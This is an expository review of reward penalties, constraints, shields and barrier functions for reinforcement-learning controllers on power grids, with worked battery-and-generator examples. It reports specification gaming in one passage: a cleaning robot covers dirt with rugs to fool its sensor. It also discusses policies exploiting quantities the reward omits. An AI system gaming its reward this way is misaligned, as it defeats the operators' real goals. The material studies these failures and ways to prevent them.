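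Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, compared three such substitutes. In their networks, solar inverters regulate the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which also causes losses. A linear function of the distance from 1.0 per unit is steep even inside the permitted band, so the policy may waste reactive power correcting voltages that are already acceptable. A quadratic function avoids much of this waste but may correct violations slowly. Their own bowl-shaped function is steep outside the band and flattens towards 1.0. No function was best on every network. The linear one worked best on the network with 33 nodes, the bowl-shaped one on the network with 141, and the quadratic one on the network with 322.

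Designers often use a large terminal penalty for outright failure. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer* (2022) ends the simulation with a reward of −200 if the power system crashes. This penalty must be large compared with the points lost by continuing. If each ordinary step loses 3 points and 100 steps remain, continuing loses 300 points and crashing immediately loses 200, so the best policy is to crash.

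Termination can also weaken the other penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robotics paper, examines a method that multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that approaches 1 for severe violations. This shrinks penalties as well as positive rewards, so during a severe violation the robot can use any amount of power without penalty. The paper's remedy is to reward low power use instead of penalising high power use, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

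### The PowerGym reward

*PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) uses the negative of the classical voltage optimisation objective as its reward. The policy acts once an hour for a simulated day. It can switch capacitors, change the tap settings of voltage regulators, and charge or discharge batteries, which start the day full. The table lists everything the reward subtracts in the paper's 13-node network.

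| Quantity | What the reward subtracts | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | At each node, the excess of the highest phase over 1.05 plus the shortfall of the lowest phase below 0.95 | 1 |
| Losses | Power lost as a share of total power | 10 |
| Capacitors | Each switch on or off | 1/33 |
| Regulators | Each tap step | 1/33 |
| Battery discharge | Discharge power as a share of its maximum | 6/33 |
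| Final charge | Gap between the final and initial state of charge, at the last step only | 0 |

The voltage limits come from the US standard, and the penalties on switching and discharging are there to slow wear.

These weights determine how the controller trades off tap changes, voltage violations and losses. Moving a regulator by one tap subtracts about 0.03 from the reward once, while a node at 1.06 subtracts 0.01 every hour. If one tap step would cure that violation, the step raises the total reward only if the violation would otherwise last more than three hours. Cutting losses from 3% to 2% of total power adds 0.1 an hour, as much as curing the same violation at ten nodes. A voltage standard gives the designer the limit but not the penalty for exceeding it, so the designer must judge how large the penalty should be even for a well-documented quantity.

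The reward also has gaps. It counts only the worst phase in each direction, so a node with three phases at 1.06 is penalized no more than a node with one. It has no term for line loading, so an overloaded line lowers the reward only through the extra losses. The default weight on final charge is zero, so the policy can finish the day with an empty battery and incur a penalty only for the discharging.

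Fan and colleagues offer a variant that fills the last of these gaps. In the 13-node network, it raises the weight on final charge to 100/33, so ending the day with an empty battery lowers the reward by about 3 points. They tested such a term in a 123-node network. At normal load, the batteries hardly discharged with or without it. At 2.5 times the normal load, the policy with the extra term used its batteries less and finished closer to the initial charge, but had larger voltage violations.

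### A penalty on battery use

The two-source example shows the same kind of shift in a case simple enough to solve by hand. With an imbalance of e = 10 − b − g, the fuel-saving reward −e² − 0.1g² empties the battery. Suppose the designer notices this and adds a penalty on battery use:

r = −e² − 0.1g² − wb².

At the optimum, a small increase in power from either source costs as much as it saves by reducing the imbalance. Setting the derivatives to zero gives e = 0.1g = wb, and therefore e = 10/(11 + 1/w).

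| Weight w | Battery b | Generator g | Imbalance e | Full battery lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 30 minutes |
| 0.01 | 9.01 MW | 0.90 MW | 0.09 MW | 33 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.76 MW | 4.76 MW | 0.48 MW | 63 minutes |
| 1 | 0.83 MW | 8.33 MW | 0.83 MW | 6 hours |

The penalty spares the battery, but the generator produces more and, at w = 1, more than 8% of demand goes unserved. Without the penalty, supply matched demand exactly. An operator who cares about the battery's charge might welcome the extra generation but would probably not accept the shortfall.

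The designer can repair this too by multiplying the balance term by 100. With w still at 1, this gives b = 0.91, g = 9.08 and a shortfall of about 9 kilowatts. The split between the sources doesn't change, because b/g is always 0.1/w. The generator now carries almost the whole load. That may be fine, but if running near full power wears the generator out, the reward may have another omission.

The penalty also applies to discharge power, not to stored charge. At w = 1 and steady demand, this split still empties the battery after six hours. If the operator wants energy left at the end of the day, the reward needs a term for that, like the final-charge term in PowerGym.

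### How large a weight has to be

With quadratic penalties, a small shortfall remains whatever the weights. Near zero, e² is almost flat, so a small imbalance adds almost no penalty but saves some fuel and charge. Smooth penalties generally match a limit exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, according to *CSPO* (2026), while certain penalties with a kink can do so at a finite weight.

A linear penalty has such a kink. If k|e| replaces e² in the example with w = 1, then with k = 1 the policy stops adding power once another megawatt would add more than 1 point of fuel or battery penalty. This happens at g = 5 and b = 0.5, which leaves 4.5 MW of demand unserved. Some shortfall remains until k reaches about 1.82, after which it is exactly zero and raising k further changes nothing. This threshold is the *shadow price* of balance (also called a Lagrange multiplier), meaning the fuel and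 battery penalty per megawatt for the last bit of supply needed to meet demand.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for penalties on failure, which is probably the best theoretical argument for this approach. They assume that if no controller can avoid failure forever from a given state, failure comes within T_f steps. Under this assumption, there is a finite penalty p\* above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much as the best safe policy.

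The required penalty can be very large, though, because discounting makes it grow in proportion to 1/γ^T_f. That multiplier is only 1.2 if γ = 0.99 and failure follows within 20 steps, but it is about 38,000 if γ = 0.9 and failure takes 100 steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the first state from which failure is inevitable. If a blackout becomes unavoidable once the battery is empty, the penalty would apply when the battery runs out.

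Their proof covers deterministic systems and exactly optimal policies, and they leave open whether it extends to neural networks. In practice, a large weight can make training harder. *CSPO* lists noisier updates and excessive caution among the side effects, and *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in voltage control, where a large weight restricts exploration but a small one leaves violations in place. The range of workable weights can be narrow. In a simulated robot task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 led to massive violations, while a weight of 5 kept policies from learning to earn any reward.

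Designers usually find the weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe an example that took seven runs to get a neural network to use about half its parameters. They argue that a weight has no meaning by itself, since it compares quantities in different units, and that it rarely carries over to a new problem. For example, *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) follows earlier advice to set the weight on reactive power at 0.1 for the 322-node network and 0.01 for the 141-node one.

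The right comfort penalty also varies between buildings. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tuned a comfort penalty for a model-based heating controller on 30 training scenarios. On 48 unseen buildings, the tuned penalty scored 3.9% worse than a hard comfort limit because the shadow price of comfort varied with the building and the climate. A weight far above every shadow price would have been safe, but a reinforcement-learning policy trained with a fixed comfort weight almost four times the shadow price still didn't learn to keep rooms comfortable.

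Despite these difficulties, penalties have advantages. If comfort is worth less to the owner than it costs to provide, the best controller lets the temperature drift, and a penalty with the right weight produces that behaviour. A penalty also ranks the available actions when none can meet the requirement, as when a cold building warms up in the morning, whereas a hard limit needs a separate fallback rule.

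### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Even unlimited tuning can miss a good compromise. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome improves one quantity without worsening another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such outcomes. Suppose a grid controller can choose among three switching plans. Plan A has line losses of 0 and battery wear of 10, plan B has 6 of each, and plan C has line losses of 10 and battery wear of 0. All three are Pareto-optimal, and an operator might well prefer B because it avoids both extremes.

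Minimising a weighted sum never selects B. With weights w₁ and w₂, B's sum is 6(w₁ + w₂), while the smaller of the sums for A and C is never more than 5(w₁ + w₂). Outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it last touches the front. B is never the last point touched because it lies in a dent in the front.

Such dents don't occur if the possible outcomes form a convex set, and in convex problems the right weights can recover the solution of the constrained problem. The two-source example is convex, so raising w moves the optimum smoothly from the battery to the generator. On/off decisions such as line switching often produce dents, but continuous problems can too. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is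 x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 when the weight c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 when c is above 1, which is more cautious than necessary.

Allowing policies to act at random fills in the dents in the set of achievable trade-offs, because the set of occupancy measures is convex and so the set of expected returns is too. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, and notes that the result holds only for this class. In the switching example, choosing A half the time and C the other half gives an average of 5 on each cost, which is better than B on both. But the grid then spends every hour at one extreme or the other, and if a battery wears disproportionately fast under heavy use, the average of 5 can understate the wear.

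The weights also can't control how often a random policy takes each option. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which one action earns a reward but leads to failure, and the operator accepts a small risk of failure that allows the action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the failure penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0 to 100% earns the same, so the reward doesn't steer training towards the permitted 10%.

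In *Geometric Pareto Control*, Wu and Scaglione (2026) study the control of physical systems, including power flow. They acknowledge that their weighted sums recover only the "supported" part of the Pareto front. For the rest, one alternative they mention is minimising one cost while capping the others at a series of levels.

### Why reward shaping cannot protect the battery

Designers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, and one might hope that such a term could also look after an omitted quantity. The best-known method, *potential-based shaping*, cannot. The designer picks a function φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

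F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. A policy gets immediate credit for moving to a state with a higher potential, so it doesn't have to wait for a distant reward.

The discounted shaping rewards sum to −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because all the intermediate potentials cancel. Every policy that starts there gets the same total from shaping, so shaping can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues established this result in 1999.

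For the battery, let φ be the stored energy in MWh, starting at 5, and let γ = 0.99. A policy that drains the battery in the first step gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5 in that step and zero afterwards. A policy that keeps the battery full gets 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 at every step, which also adds up to −5 after discounting. If the original reward favours draining the battery, the shaped reward therefore favours it by exactly the same amount. Protecting the battery would require changing the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do.

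In a simulation that ends after a fixed time, the cancellation leaves a second term, the discounted potential of the final state. Designers who want to preserve the optimal policy set that final potential to zero. If they don't, the policy earns a bonus for leftover charge, which is in effect an ordinary added reward.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot with this kind of shaping. A cheap sensor counted the cells that didn't look dirty, and the shaping term guided the robot towards dirt and then towards a bin. The trained robot covered two patches of dirt with rugs and delivered none to the bin.

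### Extending an incomplete list

A reward with ten penalties is still a proxy reward if it omits an eleventh quantity that matters, and a policy may exploit the omission. The engineer replies that the list doesn't have to be complete at first, because each round of simulated training can reveal what to penalise in the next.

Osei changed the cleaning robot's reward to subtract 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt and another 2 if it ended the episode still carrying dirt. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. By Osei's count, it also ended the episode with one patch picked up but not delivered, which the second penalty was meant to prevent. The penalties may not account for all of the improvement, since half of each training batch now came from demonstrations of proper cleaning.

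The list of penalties in that experiment was provably complete. Every patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so the sensor's gain equals the true reward plus the penalised events. There is no such proof for a power grid, and simulating a single day will not reveal wear that takes years to appear.

Each added penalty also moves the optimum, as the penalty on battery use did, so weights that worked before may need tuning again. The designer has to repeat the earlier tests and check quantities that the reward ignores. PowerGym makes one such check easy because it reports the batteries' average state of charge at every step, even when the weight on final charge is zero.

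## The view that limits belong in constraints

If a reward function penalizes crossing a limit, a policy will still cross it whenever the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. This is reasonable for line losses or switch wear, where a small increase can be worth accepting, but much less so for voltage or temperature limits. If customers' equipment tolerates voltages up to 1.05 per unit, an operator won't accept 1.08 to reduce the fuel bill. Many researchers therefore keep such limits out of the reward and treat them as constraints that a policy must meet regardless of how much reward it gets.

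Ramirez and colleagues argue for this view partly on grounds of accountability. A constraint sets a level in physical units, so anyone can check whether the controller meets it, and raising the level visibly changes the specification. With a penalty, an engineer can relax the same requirement by lowering a weight from 5 to 4, which looks like routine tuning, without stating what voltage will result. They limit the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit softer preferences better. They also exempt penalties that apply only to the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, such as the voltage term in PowerGym.

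### A separate budget for each cost

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the control loop, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds a cost c that the designer keeps apart from the reward r. The cost might be the number of overloaded lines at each step. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

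maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over chance events and d is a budget that the designer chooses. With several limits, each has its own cost and budget.

The occupancy measures of Karwowski and colleagues record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Expected cost, like expected reward, is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the budget makes a flat cut through the polytope Ω. The best policy is the one that lies farthest in the reward's direction within the part that meets the budget. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and small, a linear-programming solver can find it exactly, as Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) explain in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*.

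A constraint can select behaviour that no fixed weight selects, because the cut it makes can create new corners where the policy mixes actions at random. In Massiani and colleagues' example, no fixed penalty steered the policy towards taking the risky action 10% of the time, but under a budget that permits 10%, the best policy takes it exactly that often.

### Learning the weight

Linear programming is impractical for a neural-network policy. A widely used alternative, the *Lagrangian method*, turns the constraint back into a penalty but learns the weight during training. The policy maximises

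J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

In the two-source example, the reward is again −e² − 0.1g², with e = 10 − b − g, but the designer now limits the battery's power b to 3 MW. For a given multiplier λ, setting the derivatives to zero gives b = 10 − 5.5λ, or b = 0 if that value is negative. The table starts at λ = 0, on the assumption that the policy finds the best response to each new λ.

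| Updates so far | Battery power with η = 0.1 | Battery power with η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 6.15 MW | 0 MW |
| 2 | 4.42 MW | 1.20 MW |
| 3 | 3.64 MW | 5.16 MW |
| 4 | 3.29 MW | 0.41 MW |
| 5 | 3.13 MW | 6.11 MW |
| 6 | 3.06 MW | 0 MW |

With the smaller step size, λ settles at about 1.27 and the battery at 3 MW, but every policy before that breaks the limit. With the larger one, the updates overshoot and the battery ends up alternating between zero and about 6 MW. A real policy also takes time to respond to a new multiplier, which adds to the delay.

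Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this update is what control engineers call integral control, because the multiplier accumulates past errors. They reduced the oscillation by adding terms for the present error and its rate of change. Later work refines the update further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and treats the classic update and Stooke and colleagues' version as special cases. *CSPO* adds a correction that acts only during a violation and is weaker where the cost changes steeply with the policy.

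The Lagrangian method can also find solutions that a fixed weighted sum misses. When minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, provided the multiplier update had enough damping.

None of this makes training safe. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish *safe exploration*, which requires the limits to hold throughout training, from *safe convergence*, which requires only that the final policy meet them. Safe convergence is enough for a grid controller that learns entirely in a simulator, but one that keeps learning on the real grid needs safe exploration.

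### What an average constraint permits

A policy can meet its budget and still break the limit at individual time steps, because the budget applies to an expected total. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call such a constraint "weaker than pointwise hard safety", which requires the limit to hold at every time step.

Suppose demand in the two-source example alternates between 5 and 15 MW, and the constraint limits the *average* battery power to 3 MW. If we ignore stored energy, the best policy takes nothing from the battery when demand is low and 6 MW when it is high. This meets the constraint, but the battery runs at twice the average limit in half of all steps. The policy uses the battery most at peak demand because that earns the most reward, but this is often when a grid is already under the greatest stress.

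The designer could instead define the cost as the excess over 3 MW and set the budget to zero. The average excess can be zero only if breaches practically never happen, so in theory this limits every step. But the multiplier can then never fall, because the cost is never below its budget. The analysis in *CSPO* also assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible here. Designers who want the method to work well will usually set a small positive budget and accept a few breaches.

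Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a breach 100 steps from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can use less of its budget by postponing breaches.

A limit on average cost also averages over starting conditions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum on a task where better performance tended to raise the safety cost. Policies from two standard constrained methods met the budget on average by keeping the cost low from some starting positions and pursuing the task from others. In some trials they behaved much like an unconstrained policy. A grid controller could likewise meet an average limit by overloading lines on winter evenings and keeping overloads low in summer.

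As a remedy, Sootla and colleagues give the policy the unspent part of its budget as an extra measurement and apply a large penalty at every step after the budget runs out. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within budget with probability one, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising it to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at values of 10,000 and above some runs went over again. The method still limits the total for a run rather than each step, and it doesn't prevent breaches during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a limit on each step by learning a separate multiplier for every state.

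In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested an average constraint using operating data from the East China Power Grid, a network with 5,686 lines. Their policies adjusted power stations to restore the frequency after a disturbance, while the constraint limited the average number of overloaded lines. They trained five policies that differed only in their random seeds and tested each on 20,000 cases. All five restored the frequency every time. Two also left no overloads, while the other three left them in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

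These failure rates are all below half a percent, which is good for a method that guarantees its limits only on average. But whether a policy left any overloads depended on the random seed, and nothing in the method would have stopped the failing actions. The reward also penalised overloads, so the low rates can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

### When a penalty gives the same answer

A linear penalty on imbalance removed the shortfall entirely once its weight passed the shadow price, and a linear penalty on the excess over a limit can match a constraint in the same way. For the 3 MW limit, let the reward be

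r = −e² − 0.1g² − κ·max(0, b − 3).

With κ = 1, the policy exceeds the limit and settles at b = 4.5, g = 5 and e = 0.5. With κ = 2, it settles at b = 3, g = 6.36 and e = 0.64, as it would under a hard limit. The threshold for κ is the limit's shadow price, 1.27 points per megawatt, which equals the multiplier from the Lagrangian method.

The penalty has to apply only to the excess. A penalty of 2 points on every megawatt from the battery would reduce b to zero, and the generator would supply 9.09 MW. This is the kind of fixed weighted sum that Ramirez and colleagues criticise.

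Optimisation theorists call this an *exact penalty*. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the general rule of setting the weight above the largest multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to policy updates in reinforcement learning. Milosevic and colleagues prove a version for problems with a concave objective and a convex constraint, such as the two-source example.

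These theorems remove much of the difference between penalties and constraints when the designer knows an upper bound on the multiplier. That bound is hard to obtain because the multiplier changes with conditions. If demand rises to 20 MW, the multiplier rises to 3.09 points per megawatt, and the penalty of 2 that previously worked lets the battery supply 9 MW, while a hard limit would still hold it at 3 MW. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate and uses a fixed weight of 5, which worked well across its tasks.

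### Checking an action before it runs

A learned multiplier or an exact penalty affects only what the policy learns, and a neural network can still produce a bad action in an unfamiliar state. Hard constraints restrict the action itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods with a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a check has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

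*Action masking* applies the check before the policy chooses. The filter tests every available action, sets the probability of each unverified one to zero, and rescales the rest:

π_masked(a|s) = φ(s, a)π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′)π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose a grid policy would open line A with probability 0.5, open line B with 0.2, raise a generator's output with 0.2 and do nothing with 0.1. If opening line A would overload another line, the mask removes it, and the other probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

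Masking works well for a short list of switching actions, but checking a long one takes a lot of computation. If the filter can verify only a few actions in time, the policy has little to explore and can't learn properly. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the whole range to fit within the safe limits. If a battery can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW but the safe limit is 3 MW in either direction, a request for 5 MW becomes 1.5 MW. The policy then chooses only among safe actions, but a request for 2 MW, which was already safe, is also reduced to 0.6 MW.

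A *shield* checks only the action that the policy proposes. On a power grid it could work as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as opening a line.
2. The shield simulates the action and calculates the flows and voltages that could result.
3. If all of them stay within their limits, and a safe action will still be available afterwards, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the shield rejects it and substitutes another.

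The substitute action can be a random choice among verified actions or the output of a simple fail-safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that the fail-safe controller is the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions.

Without the condition about later actions in step 3, a shield could approve a series of actions that each respect the limits but lead to a state where every action breaks a limit. If the condition holds, the guarantee follows by induction, because each approved action leads to a state where the shield can approve at least one more.

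### Projection to the nearest safe action

A shield's substitute may have little to do with what the policy wanted. *Projection* instead changes the proposed action as little as possible. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the filter solves

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over ũ, subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where s is a list of functions that are zero or negative when the action is safe. This is the form that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A safe action has to exist, and they also assume that the set of safe actions is convex, which ensures that there is only one nearest point.

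The nearest safe action can be a poor one. Suppose a designer trains the two-source policy without a limit, so it learns b = 10 and g = 0, and then adds a filter that enforces b ≤ 3. The nearest safe action is b = 3 and g = 0, because changing g would increase the distance from the policy's original action. This protects the battery but leaves 7 MW of demand unserved. The filter does not account for the balance between supply and demand unless the designer adds it as another constraint. For example, if the designer also required b + g ≥ 9.5, the filter would return b = 3 and g = 6.5.

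A policy trained with the filter in place can learn to use the generator, and the best it can do is b = 3 and g = 6.36. But the filter also makes training harder because it turns every request above 3 MW into the same action, so the reward doesn't depend on how far the request exceeded the limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

### From a power limit to an energy floor

Like the earlier penalty on battery use, the 3 MW limit applies to discharge power, not to stored energy. A full 5 MWh battery still empties, but over 100 minutes instead of 30. An operator who wants some charge left has to specify that too, for example by forbidding discharge below 20% (1 MWh).

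| Limits in force | Battery b | Generator g | Shortfall e | Stored energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | Empty after 30 minutes |
| Penalty of 1 per MW above 3 MW | 4.5 MW | 5 MW | 0.5 MW | Empty after 67 minutes |
| Hard limit of 3 MW | 3 MW | 6.36 MW | 0.64 MW | Empty after 100 minutes |
| 3 MW limit and 20% floor, first 80 minutes | 3 MW | 6.36 MW | 0.64 MW | Falls from 5 to 1 MWh |
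| 3 MW limit and 20% floor, afterwards | 0 MW | 9.09 MW | 0.91 MW | Stays at 1 MWh |

A floor that takes effect only when the battery reaches it gives the rest of the system no time to adjust. The table assumes a policy that chooses the best action for each step without planning ahead. When the battery reaches the floor after 80 minutes, it stops discharging at once. The generator has to jump from 6.36 to 9.09 MW, and the shortfall rises from 0.64 to 0.91 MW.

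### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* makes the restriction tighten gradually. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the energy floor it could be h = E − 1, where E is the stored energy in MWh. The filter permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The inequality therefore keeps the set of states with h ≥ 0 *forward invariant*, which means that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite sign convention, in which h is negative inside the safe set.

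The stored energy falls as fast as the battery delivers power, so dh/dt = −b and the condition becomes b ≤ α(E − 1). With α(h) = 3h and time in hours, the condition would let a full battery supply up to 12 MW, so at first only the 3 MW limit matters. After an hour the battery holds 2 MWh, and from then on the barrier condition allows less than 3 MW. Twenty minutes later, when the plain floor would have cut the battery off, it still supplies 1.1 MW and the generator has climbed to 8.09 MW. The stored energy approaches 1 MWh but never reaches it.

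Digital controllers act at intervals, so they need a version for time steps:

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − β)hₖ, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.1, the margin to the limit may shrink by at most 10% per step, so a margin that starts positive can't become negative.

In many physical systems, the state x changes as dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the action. The barrier condition is then linear in u, so projecting the policy's proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy it takes only a small quadratic optimisation at each step. Finding h is harder, because some available action must satisfy the inequality at every state in the safe set, and an obvious choice of h may fail this test. For instance, a transformer's temperature can keep rising after its load falls. An h based on temperature alone might permit actions until it is too late to prevent overheating, so the designer would have to include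 the rate of heating.

### What the guarantees assume

The methods need different things from the designer.

| Method | What it promises | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | The expected total stays within budget if training succeeds | A cost signal and a place to train |
| Action masking | Every action passes the check | A check fast enough to test all the actions |
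| Shield | Every action passes the check | A check of one action and a verified substitute |
| Projection | Every action satisfies the inequalities | Inequalities that define a non-empty, convex set of safe actions |
| Barrier function | The state never leaves the safe set | A valid h and equations for how actions change it |

Lagrangian training needs no model beyond the environment the policy learns in, but the hard methods need one that covers everything the real system might do that could affect whether the limit is met. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model *conformant*. It can be much simpler than the real system, but it has to allow for the worst case. If demand can jump by 2 MW between steps, the check must account for that jump. A shield that simulates the grid only with all lines in service doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold when one fails, so it enforces N-0 rather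 than N-1. If a disturbance has no upper bound, a hard guarantee is generally impossible.

The check also requires the system's present state. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the full state to within a known error. Battery controllers estimate the state of charge instead of measuring it directly. If the estimate can be 5 percentage points too high, the filter has to stop discharge at an estimated 25% to keep the true charge at or above 20%. On a distribution network with voltage sensors at only a few nodes, the filter would have to estimate the other voltages and allow for errors in the same way.

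A filter can also enforce limits only if a safe action exists. Suppose the generator in the example can add only 0.1 MW per minute and the operator sets a hard limit of 1 MW on unserved demand. A filter that looks only one minute ahead would let the battery supply 3 MW until it reached the floor. The generator would then be at about 6.4 MW and need nearly half an hour to reach 9 MW. Stopping the battery would break the 1 MW limit by leaving more than 3 MW unserved, and continuing would take the battery below the floor.

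Predictive filters avoid this problem by planning further ahead. Before allowing an action, the filter searches for later actions that would bring the system to a state it can hold indefinitely, such as the generator carrying the load alone. If it can't find a new plan at a later step, it follows the rest of the old one. In the example, the filter would make the generator start raising its output well before the battery reached its minimum charge.

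Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems for barrier filters: cases in which no action satisfies the conditions, and *deadlock*, in which the system stays safe but can no longer make progress towards its goal. When stability goals conflict with other constraints, designers often relax the stability condition by some amount δ and penalise δ², so they still have to choose a penalty weight.

The evidence for power systems was still thin when Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the field. Of the 47 studies they found of reinforcement learning with hard guarantees, six concerned power systems, and all six used simulators.

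### What a constraint leaves unprotected

Even with a perfect model and perfect measurements, a constraint protects only what it covers. With both limits in place, the battery never supplies more than 3 MW or falls below 20%. But the reward still gives no value to energy above that floor, so if demand lasts long enough, a policy will use all of it, even if the operator hoped to have half the charge left. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an omitted attribute ends at its minimum value. A hard limit raises that minimum from an empty battery to a level the operator chose, but it does not remove the incentive to drain the battery to that level.

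The limits also increase the generator's output, which is now 9.09 MW. If the generator wears out quickly above 8 MW, the designer needs another constraint, and capping g at 8 MW increases the shortfall to 2 MW. A grid policy with hard limits on line loading could likewise choose a switching plan that meets all of them but leaves the oscillations poorly damped. Designers have to anticipate which quantities matter whether they use constraints or penalties.

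Supporters of constraints can reply that at least the quantities on their list are certain to be safe, whatever the policy has learned, as long as the assumptions hold. A sound shield would have stopped even the untrained policies of Papadopoulos and colleagues from crashing the grid, wherever a safe alternative existed. A penalty, even an exact one, protects the grid only if training finds a near-optimal policy. With a hard filter, engineers can verify the model and the check without analysing a neural network, and the guarantee still holds if they later change the reward and retrain the policy.

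## Are ignored quantities exploited or only neglected? Evidence from power grids

When neither the reward nor a constraint covers a quantity, how much protection it needs depends on whether a trained policy exploits it or only neglects it. Better training makes exploitation worse, but an operator may be able to correct neglect with little loss of reward.

To distinguish exploitation from neglect, researchers have to train a policy on a reward that omits the quantity and then measure the quantity anyway. They also need a comparison, ideally with both the same policy trained on a reward that includes the quantity and a passive baseline that optimises nothing. If the policy leaves the quantity worse than the passive baseline does, it has probably traded the quantity for reward.

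### Damping on a nine-node grid

Papadopoulos and colleagues came close to this design when they trained two groups of policies on their nine-node grid. Each group had five policies, trained from different random seeds. Both groups' rewards penalised present overloads and those that would follow the loss of a line. The only difference was that one group's reward also added 20 times the damping ratio at every step. The passive baseline did nothing unless there was a present or potential overload.

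The researchers then ran every policy on the same 500 unseen episodes, each 20 steps long. The three loads varied at random in each episode, and each load could jump once, typically by about half its nominal value.

| Policy | Mean return per episode, one figure per seed |
|---|---|
| No reward for damping | 51.36, 52.35, 53.03, 52.48, 51.21 |
| Reward for damping | 58.85, 58.81, 57.62, 56.79, 56.56 |
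| Passive baseline | −7.22 |

These scores count damping for every policy, including those trained without it, so the policies trained with it had an advantage. They led by about 5.6 points on average. If the whole lead came from damping, it would correspond to a damping ratio about 1.4 percentage points higher at each step. The baseline's score was negative mainly because the slack generator, which makes up any remaining imbalance, ran outside its power limits, and damping had little to do with it.

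By the end of an episode, average damping was markedly higher in the group rewarded for it than in the other group or the baseline. Papadopoulos and colleagues give percentages only for this group and the baseline. In the best episode, one of this group's policies reached a final damping ratio of 15.37%, while the baseline reached 7.78% under the same loads. In a sample of 20 episodes, the group's lowest final ratio was 9.63% and the baseline's highest was 8.41%.

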